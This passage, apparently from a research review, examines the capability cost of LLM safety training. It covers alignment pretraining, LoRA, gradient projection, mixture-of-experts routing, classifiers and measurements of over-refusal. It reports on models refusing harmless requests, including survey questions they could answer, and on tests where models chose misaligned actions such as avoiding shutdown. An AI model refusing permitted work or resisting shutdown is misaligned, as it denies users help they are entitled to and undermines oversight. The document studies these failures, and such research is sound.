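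| With moral lessons too | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| With warning tags too | 8.4% | – |

The average was flat, but some individual scores changed. With refusals and moral lessons in the data, GSM8K fell from 7.0% to 4.7% and TriviaQA from 35.2% to 33.3%, while MMLU rose slightly. The unfiltered model was also close to chance on MMLU (27.4%) and on a common sense test with five options (18.8%), so neither score had much room to fall.

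A bigger gap is that the researchers' table of capability scores omits the model with warning tags, which was by far the safest. Using the tags to steer generation can also require more computation. Maini and colleagues designed a text generation method that considers several continuations at each step, looks one token ahead, and discards the half most likely to lead to a warning tag. Leike would count the extra computation on every answer as a performance tax even if no test score fell.

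The safety gain was already present before post-training. The base model from ordinary pretraining completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one completed 11%, and the α values in the opening example come from these figures. Adding the warning tags only during fine-tuning worked far less well, and about 30% of harmful requests still succeeded after the GSM8K training. But the researchers didn't measure capability both before and after safety tuning. They report one score per model, so it isn't clear whether starting from a safer base model also reduced the capability lost in that tuning.

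### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* added new text about AI systems that behave well, instead of changing harmful text. The idea was that a model told to act as an AI assistant will draw on what it has read about AI. The paper's 6.9B models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better text in a "midtraining" stage. To create the new text, other language models wrote millions of articles, stories and textbook passages in which an AI faces a temptation, such as avoiding shutdown, and makes the right choice.

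In the main experiment, these documents added about 1% to the data in both stages. The researchers also tried adding them only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end, half of them repeated from earlier data. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, both of which included safety examples.

Misalignment here is how often a model chose the wrong action in scenarios with two possible actions. The table shows the results when the prompt described the model as an AI. The last column is the average score on seven capability tests after post-training.

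| When the documents were added | Misaligned before post-training | Misaligned after | Capability average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 41% | 49 |
| Throughout | 9% | 12% | 45 |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 20% | 47 |
| Final billion tokens | 1% | 14% | 47 |

The documents had been written for these same scenarios, but the effect also appeared on held-out questions from textbooks, where misaligned choices before post-training fell from 40% to 6%. Filtering out text about AI helped less, lowering the rate to 31% on the original scenarios and 22% on the textbook questions.

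Adding documents late in pretraining changed the base model most, but post-training undid part of the gain. The researchers think this is because their safety examples dealt with misuse and toxicity rather than with deception or power-seeking by an AI. Even so, half a billion tokens of documents added at the end worked almost as well after post-training as five billion spread throughout pretraining. That is less data than the early experiments with preference labels would suggest is needed, although those used much smaller models and a different method.

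### Was the effect on capability "marginal"?

The researchers report "a marginal effect on general capabilities". The averages fell by two to four points, about as much as they did with some of the safety fine-tuning in earlier sections. Scores on individual tests changed more. When the documents were included throughout pretraining, the score on ARC Easy, a test of school science, fell from 85 to 74, and the score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 66 to 55. PIQA offers two answers to each question, so guessing would score about 50, and the model lost 11 of its 16 points above chance. Adding the documents late avoided most of the loss on ARC Easy but lowered the MMLU score from 53 to 47.

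Some of these losses may have little to do with alignment. The researchers added the new documents without removing any ordinary text. When they instead added documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining, PIQA fell to 54 and the average to 46. When they added the good documents to filtered data, PIQA stayed at 66, but GSM8K fell from 35 to 24. The most likely causes are the synthetic style of the documents, the changed order of the data and random variation between runs. With one run per recipe, the researchers can't tell these causes apart.

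The experiment with bad examples gave a similar result to the one with toxic text. When those documents were included throughout pretraining, the base model made misaligned choices 51% of the time, but after post-training the rate was 27%, well below the 41% for the model trained without them. When the same documents were added late, the rate was 47% or 48%. If exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to remove, the exposure may have to come early enough for later training to build on it.

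These capability scores compare finished models, so they combine any harm done by the added documents with any difference in how much capability the models lost in post-training. A model with a lower final score could therefore still have had a lower alignment tax in post-training.

### How small models' pretraining differs

Pretraining cost grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, while the cost of each answer grows mainly with the number of parameters. A developer who expects many users can therefore save money by training a small model for much longer than would otherwise make sense. This is one reason small models are often trained on far more tokens per parameter than large ones, as in the Qwen3 family.

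Small models also often learn by distillation. A larger "teacher" model writes text for the small "student" to imitate, or supplies its probabilities for each next token. This gives the student a more informative signal than ordinary text, but it can make the alignment tax harder to measure.

The teachers of the smaller Qwen3 models had already been through post-training, and a student may learn its teacher's refusals along with its mathematics. If learning those refusals weakens the student's other skills, the loss happens during distillation, and a later test of safety training would miss it. Distillation also makes a student write more like its teacher, so safety examples written by the same teacher may change the student less, as *Beyond SFT* suggested for STAR-1.

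The text used for distillation also limits what the student can learn. O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which researchers distilled models of up to 500 million parameters on filtered data, and the unwanted capabilities were hard to restore. If a developer accidentally left out useful material, the student would also lack the skills that material teaches, and an outsider might attribute the gap to the model's size.

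### Can overtraining pass for an effect of size?

Springer and colleagues use the term "catastrophic overtraining" for the poorer performance of the longer-trained OLMo-1B. They conclude from controlled experiments and theory that longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to any change, including fine-tuning.

A simple approximation shows why this matters. Near a well-trained model, the skill lost through a small change to the parameters is roughly

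$$\text{loss of skill} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,s\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

where Δ is the change and s is the model's sensitivity to it. If long pretraining has doubled s in a small model, the same safety training will cost it twice as much skill. An experimenter who compared it with a larger, less heavily trained model would record the difference as an effect of size.

Overtraining probably doesn't explain the tax that Anthropic found just below 10 billion parameters. The better version of OLMo-1B was trained on about 2,300 tokens per parameter, and the worse one on about 3,000. Anthropic trained every model in its family on 400 billion tokens, which is about 150 per parameter for the 2.7B model. Only models with fewer than about 170 million parameters passed 2,300, so if tokens per parameter is what matters, overtraining could have affected only those.

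In recent models, the apparent effect of size is more likely to come partly from the length of pretraining. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter, and Qwen3-0.6B on more than ten times as many. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the smaller model lost 6 to 13 more points of reasoning than the larger, depending on the method. Some of that gap could come from the smaller model's longer pretraining relative to its size. Longer pretraining could also have narrowed the gap, since Ramasesh and colleagues found that it reduced forgetting in image classifiers.

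Shorter pretraining would leave the small model with less skill to begin with, so it isn't an easy remedy. To separate the effects of model size and pretraining length, researchers could apply the same safety training to checkpoints, copies of a model saved during pretraining. In the Pythia family, the 1B model after 25 billion tokens has the same number of tokens per parameter as the 12B model after 300 billion, so comparing them would show the effect of size at a fixed ratio. Comparing the early 1B checkpoint with the finished 1B model would show the effect of longer pretraining. But the finished 1B model saw only 300 tokens per parameter, so the overtraining that Springer and colleagues describe might not appear. A family with much longer training runs would suit the test better.

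### The missing comparison between sizes

None of these studies applies the same pretraining intervention at several sizes and then measures the tax of later safety training. Li and colleagues used a 1B model, Maini and colleagues a 1.7B model, and the other two teams 6.9B models. Comparing the studies wouldn't help, because they changed different data and used different tests. Amin's claim that curated data removes the trade-off has the same problem, since it rests on model families that differ in many other ways.

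Both 6.9B teams say more work on scaling is needed. *Alignment Pretraining* cites earlier evidence that pretraining influences later behaviour more as model size and the amount of data grow. If that holds for good examples, large models would benefit more from them and the gap between sizes could widen. Small models might instead benefit more, because they tend to be less safe before safety training and so have more room to improve.

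A first test would need four pretraining runs, one for each combination of two model sizes and two versions of the data, followed by safety training to bring all four models to the same safety level. At $35,000 for each 6.9B model and much less for each 1B model, the pretraining would cost under $100,000, though repeating each run to measure chance variation would multiply that cost.

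## Limiting which parameters safety training changes

Developers who start from a finished model can't redo its pretraining, but they can choose which of its parameters safety training may change. The word "architecture" can refer to this choice or to the model's shape, meaning its width, depth (the number of layers) and whether it contains separate expert networks. Developers settle the shape before pretraining, and it usually changes along with size. The choice of trainable parameters is part of the training recipe, so researchers can vary it while using the same starting model.

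### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices, grids of numbers that each turn one list of values into another. Full fine-tuning can change every entry. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B A$$

W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer picks a small value for r, the rank, and α scales the change. With a rank of 1, LoRA can shift the matrix's output along only one line, by an amount that depends on the input. A rank of 8 allows eight independent directions.

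A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million parameters. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, or 0.4% as many. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, the same rank gives 16,384 trainable parameters, or 1.6%. LoRA limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change, but not how far it can change along them.

### LoRA on reasoning models

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Yihao Xue and Baharan Mirzasoleiman trained three of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal. LoRA made the models about as safe on StrongREJECT as full fine-tuning did, and kept their mathematics, science and programming scores close to the originals. The 14B model got slightly worse at programming and the 8B model slightly worse on AIME, while the 7B model improved, so the largest model had no clear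 advantage.

LoRA seems to have preserved these skills because it changed the weights in fewer directions. It trained for longer than full fine-tuning, ten epochs compared with five, at the same learning rate. Full fine-tuning altered most layers of the 14B model in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, but a LoRA rank of 1 was enough to make the model safe. Training one type of matrix in 16 of the model's 48 layers worked almost as well as training it in every layer, provided the 16 came from the middle of the network.

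Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the result with a simplified linear model in which the old and new tasks use unrelated inputs. The old weights only add noise to the new task, so full fine-tuning eventually erases them. LoRA spends as many directions as it needs on the new task, and any spare ones go towards erasing the strongest parts of the old one. The loss on the old task is then at most about

$$C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{D}$$

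where C is the loss after complete forgetting, r_new is the number of directions the new task needs, and D is roughly the number that carry the old skill. Suppose safety needs one direction and a developer uses a rank of 8, which leaves seven spare. If D is 118.5, the old task suffers at most about 6% of complete forgetting. If D is 15.5, the limit is 45%.

The theory therefore predicts that LoRA protects a complex skill such as reasoning better than a simple one. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and measured its skill on three language-understanding tests. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and skill. They suggest this is because following instructions takes fewer directions than reasoning. But this model also had less than a quarter as many parameters as their smallest reasoning model, so its size could explain the result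 just as well.

### LoRA on chat models

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, got better results with larger chat models. They fine-tuned three of them on 4,000 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests reworded to get past a model's safeguards) paired with safe responses. In some full fine-tuning runs, they added 12,000 general examples. The table shows how often jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak test succeeded and two capability scores.

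| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before | 40.1% | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| | Full | 0.1% | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| | Full, with general data | 16.3% | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.8% | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 18.3% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | Full | 0.1% | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| | Full, with general data | 15.3% | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| | LoRA | 0.5% | 53.5 | 45.6 |
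| Mistral-7B | Before | 56.7% | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| | Full | 0.0% | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| | Full, with general data | 29.4% | 55.5 | 14.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.2% | 53.4 | 12.6 |

Full fine-tuning on safety data alone produced the safest models, so comparing its losses with LoRA's isn't entirely fair. Full fine-tuning with general data is a better comparison because it left every model less safe than LoRA did. It still lowered Qwen's MATH500 score by 9.8 points, while LoRA lowered it by 1.0. But Llama and Mistral did better on MMLU after full fine-tuning with general data than after LoRA.

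Guessing earns about 25 on MMLU, so forgetting alone can't explain the models' scores of 9.3 and 6.3. Mou and colleagues found that these models often refused harmless questions. Llama's starting score also looks too low. It rose by nine points when the researchers added general data, and Sun and colleagues measured 71.1 for the same model before safety training. Some of the changes in MMLU are therefore probably due to how the models present their answers.

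Young uses a rough estimate to explain why LoRA does so little damage. In a model of width d, an unrelated capability has an average squared overlap of 1/d with any direction, so its overlap with a rank-r update is about r/d. For a rank of 8, that is about 0.2% at a width of 4,096 and 0.8% at a width of 1,024. By this estimate, the overlap is four times as large in the narrower model, but tiny in both.

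Young compares the 0.2% with a finding that LoRA kept losses within 1%. The 0.2% is a squared overlap, and the loss in test scores also depends on how far the update moves the model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Mistral's MMLU score fell by 6% under LoRA, far more than either figure.

### When LoRA costs more than full fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues also tested LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in five of six comparisons it increased the loss on IFEval:

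| IFEval points lost | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT then DPO | 12.4 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 10.2 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 26.1 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT then DPO | 24.0 | 50.5 |

A larger gain in safety might explain some of Qwen's extra loss with LoRA, since its StrongREJECT score after SFT was 95.5 with LoRA and 90.5 without. It can't explain Llama's extra loss after SFT, because Llama's scores with and without LoRA were almost equal. The exception was Llama after DPO alone, where LoRA greatly reduced the loss but also left the model less safe than training without LoRA did, with a StrongREJECT score of about 87 instead of 98.

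The two teams' results are much closer on MMLU. After SFT with LoRA, both models lost about two points in Sun and colleagues' tests and one point in Mou and colleagues'. The results differ mainly on instruction following, which Mou and colleagues measured by general conversation quality and Sun and colleagues by obedience to exact rules. LoRA may protect knowledge and reasoning better than obedience to such rules, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory would suggest. Different training settings could also explain the difference, since a low-rank update can still be large.

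### Removing the harmful part of each update

LoRA limits the number of directions without checking whether they matter for other skills. Gradient projection does check. A gradient lists how quickly a loss rises as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Sun and colleagues change the safety gradient before each update:

1. They calculate the gradient of the model's loss on small sets of general data, with one set for each skill they want to protect.
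2. They turn these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix U.
3. They calculate the safety gradient g and subtract the part that lies along the protected directions:

$$\tilde g = g - U(U^{\top} g)$$

4. They update the parameters with what remains, and recalculate the protected directions every few steps.

A model with only two parameters might have a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) for general skill and a safety gradient of (1, −2). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the part to remove is −1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.6, −0.8). Subtracting it from the safety gradient leaves (1.6, −1.2). The table shows the effect of one update with a learning rate of 0.1, assuming both losses change linearly over such a short distance.

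| Update | Change in parameters | Change in safety loss | Change in general loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (−0.10, 0.20) | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Projected | (−0.16, 0.12) | −0.40 | 0 |

Projection keeps 80% of the safety improvement and avoids the harm to general skill. But it removes the shared part even when that part would improve both safety and general skill. If the safety gradient were (2, 1), an ordinary update would lower the safety loss by 0.5 and the general loss by 0.2. The projected update would lower the safety loss by only 0.1 and leave the general loss unchanged, losing the alignment bonus.

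### Projection at three model sizes

Sun and colleagues tested projection on three sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows how many IFEval points each model lost.

| Model | SFT | SFT with projection | DPO | DPO with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 5.4 | −1.3 | 6.5 | 0.2 |
| 3B | 3.3 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 7B | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Under ordinary DPO, the smallest model lost about six times as much as the largest, but projection removed almost all of that loss without adding any parameters. It also raised the 0.5B model's StrongREJECT score from 74.8 to 80.0. With SFT, projection lowered the StrongREJECT scores by about one to three points. On a second safety test, about stereotypes, it raised the 0.5B model's score from 79.3 to 96.7 and left the other two models at 100. The comparison covers only three sizes, and differences of a point or two may be noise because IFEval has about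 540 prompts. Even so, it is some of the best evidence that a small model's extra alignment tax can come from the training method.

Some losses remained in the main experiments. After SFT with projection, Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.0 points on IFEval, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 7.8 points on AdvGLUE, which tests understanding of deliberately altered text. Qwen's AdvGLUE loss was only slightly larger without projection. When the researchers trained Qwen with SFT and then DPO, projection increased the loss on MMLU from 1.4 points to 2.9.

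Projection can protect only the skills that its general data represent. Sun and colleagues used one set of data for helpfulness and another for truthfulness. When they protected only helpfulness during DPO, Qwen's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 3.3% to 1.9%, but it fell only to 3.2% when they protected only truthfulness. Projection lengthened the SFT run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in general data took over four hours.

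### Using directions that general text leaves empty

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) protects general skill by looking at the inputs to each weight matrix instead of at gradients. Suppose a matrix takes two input values, and the second is always zero on general text. Training can then change the column that multiplies the second value without affecting the output on general text. The input directions that general text doesn't use form the null space.

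The researchers ran 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the original model and recorded the inputs to each matrix. Real inputs rarely leave a direction with no activity, so the researchers counted any direction with very little activity as part of the null space. They then trained with a version of GRPO that restricts every safety update to those directions, without the usual KL penalty.

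On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the share of successful attacks fell from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Most capability scores changed by less than a point:

| Test | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 23.2 | 22.5 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
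| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 5.7 | 5.0 | 37.8 | 39.0 |
| MATH | 27.6 | 27.1 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| GSM8K | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |

Young names mathematics and coding as the exceptions, but the largest loss was Llama's 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following. As with LoRA, that seems to have been the hardest skill to protect.

Niu and colleagues also trained with GRPO alone. Without a KL penalty, the models became safe but lost a lot of general skill. Adding the penalty preserved more skill but left the models much less safe. This supports the view that the direction of an update matters more than its size.

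Model size could still matter if a small model has fewer empty directions. When the researchers increased the general data from 500 to 2,000 examples, general skill improved but safety got worse, because the larger sample left fewer of these directions for safety updates. Both of their models had seven or eight billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether a narrower model would run out sooner.

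### Adapters on models up to 530 billion parameters

*Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang et al., 2022) varied both model size and which parameters were trained. Wang et al. made models less toxic by training them further on non-toxic text. In some runs they trained the whole model, and in others they froze it and trained only adapters, which are small extra layers.

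Wang et al. tested detoxification on models from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. Models pretrained on the same text were about equally toxic at every size, but larger ones were harder to detoxify. For large models, training adapters gave a better trade-off between toxicity and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than training the whole model. Limiting which parameters change can therefore help very large models too.

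There was also a practical reason to try adapters at that scale. Wang et al. report that the 530B model needed 16 graphics processors to generate text but 280 to calculate gradients for training. Their results contradict the idea that small models are always harder to make safe, at least for toxic language.

### Does the shape of the model matter?

None of these experiments varies width or depth at a fixed parameter count. Anthropic's model family doesn't separate width from depth either, because Askell and colleagues kept their ratio constant. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* gives some reason to expect that width matters, but neither Young's theory nor Amin's division of scores by width can confirm it.

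Researchers could test Young's theory by comparing two models with different widths but about the same number of parameters. The number of parameters in a transformer's layers grows roughly with depth times the square of width, so 32 layers of width 2,048 have about as many parameters as 8 layers of width 4,096. Researchers could pretrain both models on the same text and give them the same safety training. The theory predicts that chance overlap between safety and other skills would be half as large in the wider model. But researchers would have to allow for differences in skill that the two models would probably have before safety training.

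The size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean either its total number of parameters or the number it uses for each token. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, choosing 8 of the 128 experts in each layer. It isn't obvious whether to compare its alignment tax with that of an ordinary 3B model or a 30B one.

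*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that full fine-tuning can teach the router to send harmful requests to experts that already refuse them, leaving the unsafe experts unchanged. When the researchers restored the original routing, the safety gains collapsed. Experts that refuse can also come to dominate the model's answers, which causes needless refusals and weakens other skills.

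Liang and colleagues' own method scores each expert by how much more often it is active when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses the plain version of the same request. An expert active for 40% of successful jailbreaks and 15% of refused requests scores 0.25. The method trains only the experts that score above a chosen threshold, with the router frozen, then freezes the experts and trains the router to treat jailbreaks like the plain requests. Liang and colleagues report that this preserved general skills in three models with up to 47 billion parameters. They didn't compare these models with ordinary ones of the same size, so the result can't show whether a mixture of experts raises or lowers the tax.

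### Moving safety into a separate classifier

A developer can also leave the model's parameters alone and have a separate classifier block harmful requests or responses. The model keeps all its skills, so its alignment tax, as usually calculated, is zero. But the classifier takes computing power, and Sun and colleagues point out that it also adds delay and makes the system more complex.

A separate safety classifier adds proportionally more computing to a small model than to a large one. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, so it would need about 13 times as much computing per token as a 0.6B model, but about 2% as much as a 405B one. So by Leike's measure, the classifier can impose a large performance tax on a small model even if no test score falls.

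The other drawback of a classifier is that it blocks some harmless requests. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those but blocks 1% of harmless requests. It would stop 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. If it also blocked 1% of test questions, a model that answers 70% of them correctly would score about 69.3% with the classifier running, although the model itself had lost no skill.

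## When the cost appears as refusals

A separate classifier can make a system less useful without harming the underlying model. Safety training can have a similar effect by teaching the model itself to refuse harmless requests that it could have answered well. Ordinary capability tests can miss this problem, which is called over-refusal.

Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly. After safety training it knows just as much, but it declines a fifth of the questions, easy and hard alike. Its useful score is

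$$\text{share answered correctly} = (1-r)\,a$$

where r is the refusal rate and a is the accuracy on the questions it does answer. Here that is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Researchers who score only the answered questions will still report 70% and find no tax. If the model declines only questions that it would have got wrong, they will report 87.5%, which looks like an alignment bonus.

Counting refusals as errors avoids this problem but makes refusals look like forgetting. This may partly explain why Mou and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models scored below chance on MMLU. Most capability tests also contain few questions that sound dangerous, so a model could answer every question and still refuse to help a nurse who asks about overdoses.

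### Measuring needless refusals

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* uses two rates. The violation rate is how often a model's response breaks the safety policy, and the false refusal rate is how often the model declines a harmless prompt. Developers need both, because a model that refuses everything never breaks the policy. Meta measures false refusals with borderline prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. An example is a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend.

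How often a model appears to refuse harmless requests depends heavily on which prompts researchers choose. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used four tests of this over-refusal. OKTest contains clearly harmless prompts, and XSTest uses figures of speech and words with two meanings. WildGuard imitates real users' requests, while OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that come close to subjects such as violence and self-harm. On a scale where 100 is best, GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 96 on OKTest, 92 on XSTest, 87 on WildGuard and 15 on OR-Bench. A study that used only XSTest would find little over-refusal in this model.

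### Opinion surveys as a test of hidden knowledge

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tried to separate the knowledge models contain from the answers they give. They gave 26 models 864 questions from two opinion surveys to answer for 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. In some prompts they told the model to imagine being a citizen of the country, and in others they asked how an average citizen would respond.

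The right answer is the country's average in the survey. Accuracy is 1 minus the model's distance from that average, as a fraction of the length of the scale. If the average is 3 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, it scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

The researchers classed 47 questions as benign, such as how important family is, and 29 as sensitive, such as whether homosexuality is justifiable. Their safety tax is the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the rate on benign ones. The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones, so their safety tax was 11.5 percentage points. The safety tax differs from the alignment tax, which compares a model before and after training. It also leaves out any general reluctance to answer, so a model that refused every question would have a safety tax of zero.

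The models often seem to have been able to answer the questions they refused. When a model refused, Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities it gave to each point on the scale at the start of its response. The answers implied by those probabilities had an average accuracy of 0.718 on sensitive questions, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. The team calls this the "alignment veto". The difference is small, and it vanished on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. But refusing still makes a model less useful, even if the withheld answers are only as accurate as the others.

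Rewording the prompt also brought out some of these answers. When told to imagine being from Qatar, ALLaM-7B, a model specialised in Arabic, refused to answer whether it would support a woman as president or prime minister. When asked about an average Qatari instead, it gave 2 on a four-point scale, matching the survey average. Across all the models, the refusal rate on sensitive questions fell from 24.1% to 17.6% with the rewording.

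### Refusals at each stage of OLMo 3

The Allen Institute released versions of OLMo 3 from several stages of training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when refusals increased. The table shows their results for the 32B model on sensitive questions. The last column uses the formula above, which counts a refusal as zero.

| Latest training stage | Refused | Accuracy when answered | Accuracy counting refusals |
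|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 20.5% | 0.477 | 0.38 |
| SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 | 0.54 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 | 0.43 |

From SFT to the end of training, refusals almost quadrupled while accuracy on answered questions rose. A researcher who scored only the answered questions would conclude that the model had improved. DPO doubled the refusals, but better answers offset them, so the net loss came entirely from reinforcement learning.

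That final stage used verifiable rewards, which usually means rewarding answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. It isn't obvious why this would make a model refuse survey questions. The comparison shows when refusals rose, but not which data or settings raised them.

The base model's 20.5% probably reflects a failure to answer in the required form, which is common in base models, rather than caution. Base models also showed no comparable gap between sensitive and benign questions. Measuring from the base model would therefore hide much of the later increase.

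The rise in accuracy could partly reflect which questions the model stopped answering. Zahraei and colleagues checked this on the 7B model by measuring accuracy only on the cases it answered at every stage. Accuracy still rose, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after DPO, so selection doesn't explain all of the improvement.

### Does the recipe decide, and not size?

Zahraei and colleagues conclude that "Scale does not predict the tax; the recipe does." Across 17 models with known parameter counts, the Spearman correlation between size and safety tax was 0.169 (p = 0.517). Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. If size and tax were unrelated, a sample of 17 models would show a correlation at least this strong about half the time.

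Finding no relationship among only 17 models is weak evidence that none exists. In a sample this size, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.34 to 0.60, so the data are consistent with refusals falling moderately as models get larger, not changing, or rising strongly.

It also isn't clear which 17 models these are. The paper lists 17 instruction-tuned models, but two are OpenAI models of undisclosed size, which leaves 15 of known size. If the two models needed to reach 17 are earlier stages of models already in the sample, they add little independent information.

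Errors in detecting refusals probably affected the correlation too. Three people reread 500 responses that an automatic judge had labelled as refusals and found that 136 contained a real answer. Often the model had said that it lacked the data and then given a number. When the researchers corrected the labels, the tax fell from 20.5 points to 1.9 for FANAR-1.9B, the smallest model, and from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B. It changed much less for the others. Lowering the smallest model's tax would push the correlation upwards, towards more refusals in larger models.

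There were only 29 sensitive questions, so each refusal adds 3.4 percentage points to a model's refusal rate. The instruction-tuned models refused 42% of the questions about LGBTQ+ people but 7% of those about racial and ethnic tolerance, so a different mix of topics could have produced a very different alignment tax.

The evidence that training method matters is much stronger than the evidence that size does. ALLaM-7B and OLMo-3-7B are the same size, but their alignment taxes were 37.6 and 9.8 points. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones, and it answered the sensitive ones more accurately than any other model tested. Alignment therefore doesn't have to cause a high refusal rate.

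But the paper's results also suggest an effect of size. At the final stage, the 32B OLMo 3 model had a tax of 25.3 points, compared with 9.8 for the 7B model trained with the same recipe. Gemma 3, Google's open model family, shows no steady trend as size increases. Its 12B model refused 0.7% of sensitive questions and its 27B model 5.2%, with the 4B model in between. The results support the weaker conclusion that recipes make a large difference, but they can't rule out an effect of size within a recipe.

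Two other studies that compared model families also did not train different sizes in the same way. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found no effect of parameter count on refusals of politically sensitive requests, and an 8B Llama model refused more than the larger models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave 16 models harmless tasks along with a description of a person to imitate. When the task was to judge offensiveness, Llama2-13B refused 87% of the time and Llama3-8B 23%. Both results show that a model's family and generation matter.

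### Safety data for an 8B and a 70B model

Meta came closer to that experiment. It trained Llama 3 models of 8B and 70B parameters on various mixtures of safety and helpfulness data, then plotted the violation and false refusal rates for each mixture. This is how it found that the 8B model needs a larger share of safety data. It also found the two rates harder to balance in smaller models, because larger ones were better at telling harmful prompts from borderline ones.

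This is direct evidence that model size has an effect, but the magnitude is uncertain. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* plots the two models' false refusal rates without printing the values, and it doesn't show how much the results would vary between repeated runs.

The false refusal figures it does report are relative changes for the 405B model with the Llama Guard 3 classifier. In English, filtering users' prompts cut violations by 76% and raised false refusals by 95%. Filtering the model's responses cut violations by 75% and raised false refusals by 25%. So for the same model and almost the same gain in safety, filtering prompts caused nearly four times as many extra false refusals as filtering responses.

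Meta's finding may help explain the OLMo 3 result. If a small model learns less from a given share of safety data, then a large model trained on identical data could learn to refuse more, as OLMo-3-32B did. A developer who wants both models to be equally safe will give the small one more safety data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports that too much safety data leads to exaggerated refusals on XSTest. A small model might therefore refuse fewer harmless requests than a large model trained on the same data, but more than a large model that is equally safe.

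Meta reduced false refusals in Llama 3 by adding borderline prompts with helpful answers to both the SFT and DPO data. It also chose a different safety mixture for each model size, so the released models differ in training recipe as well as size.

### A minimum size, then diminishing returns

Deniz and colleagues tested 121 models on safety, security and privacy. Overall scores rose quickly up to about 4 billion parameters and slowly after that. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score was 59.0 at 0.8B, 73.4 at 4B and 76.3 at 27B. They conclude that a model needs a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour, and that above that size the alignment method matters more than size.

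The overall score averages nine areas, including factual accuracy and code security, so its plateau may not hold for over-refusal. The table shows the scores for over-refusal and safety separately. A higher over-refusal score means fewer needless refusals.

| Model | Over-refusal score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.3 | 93.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.0 | 93.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.6 | 92.7 |
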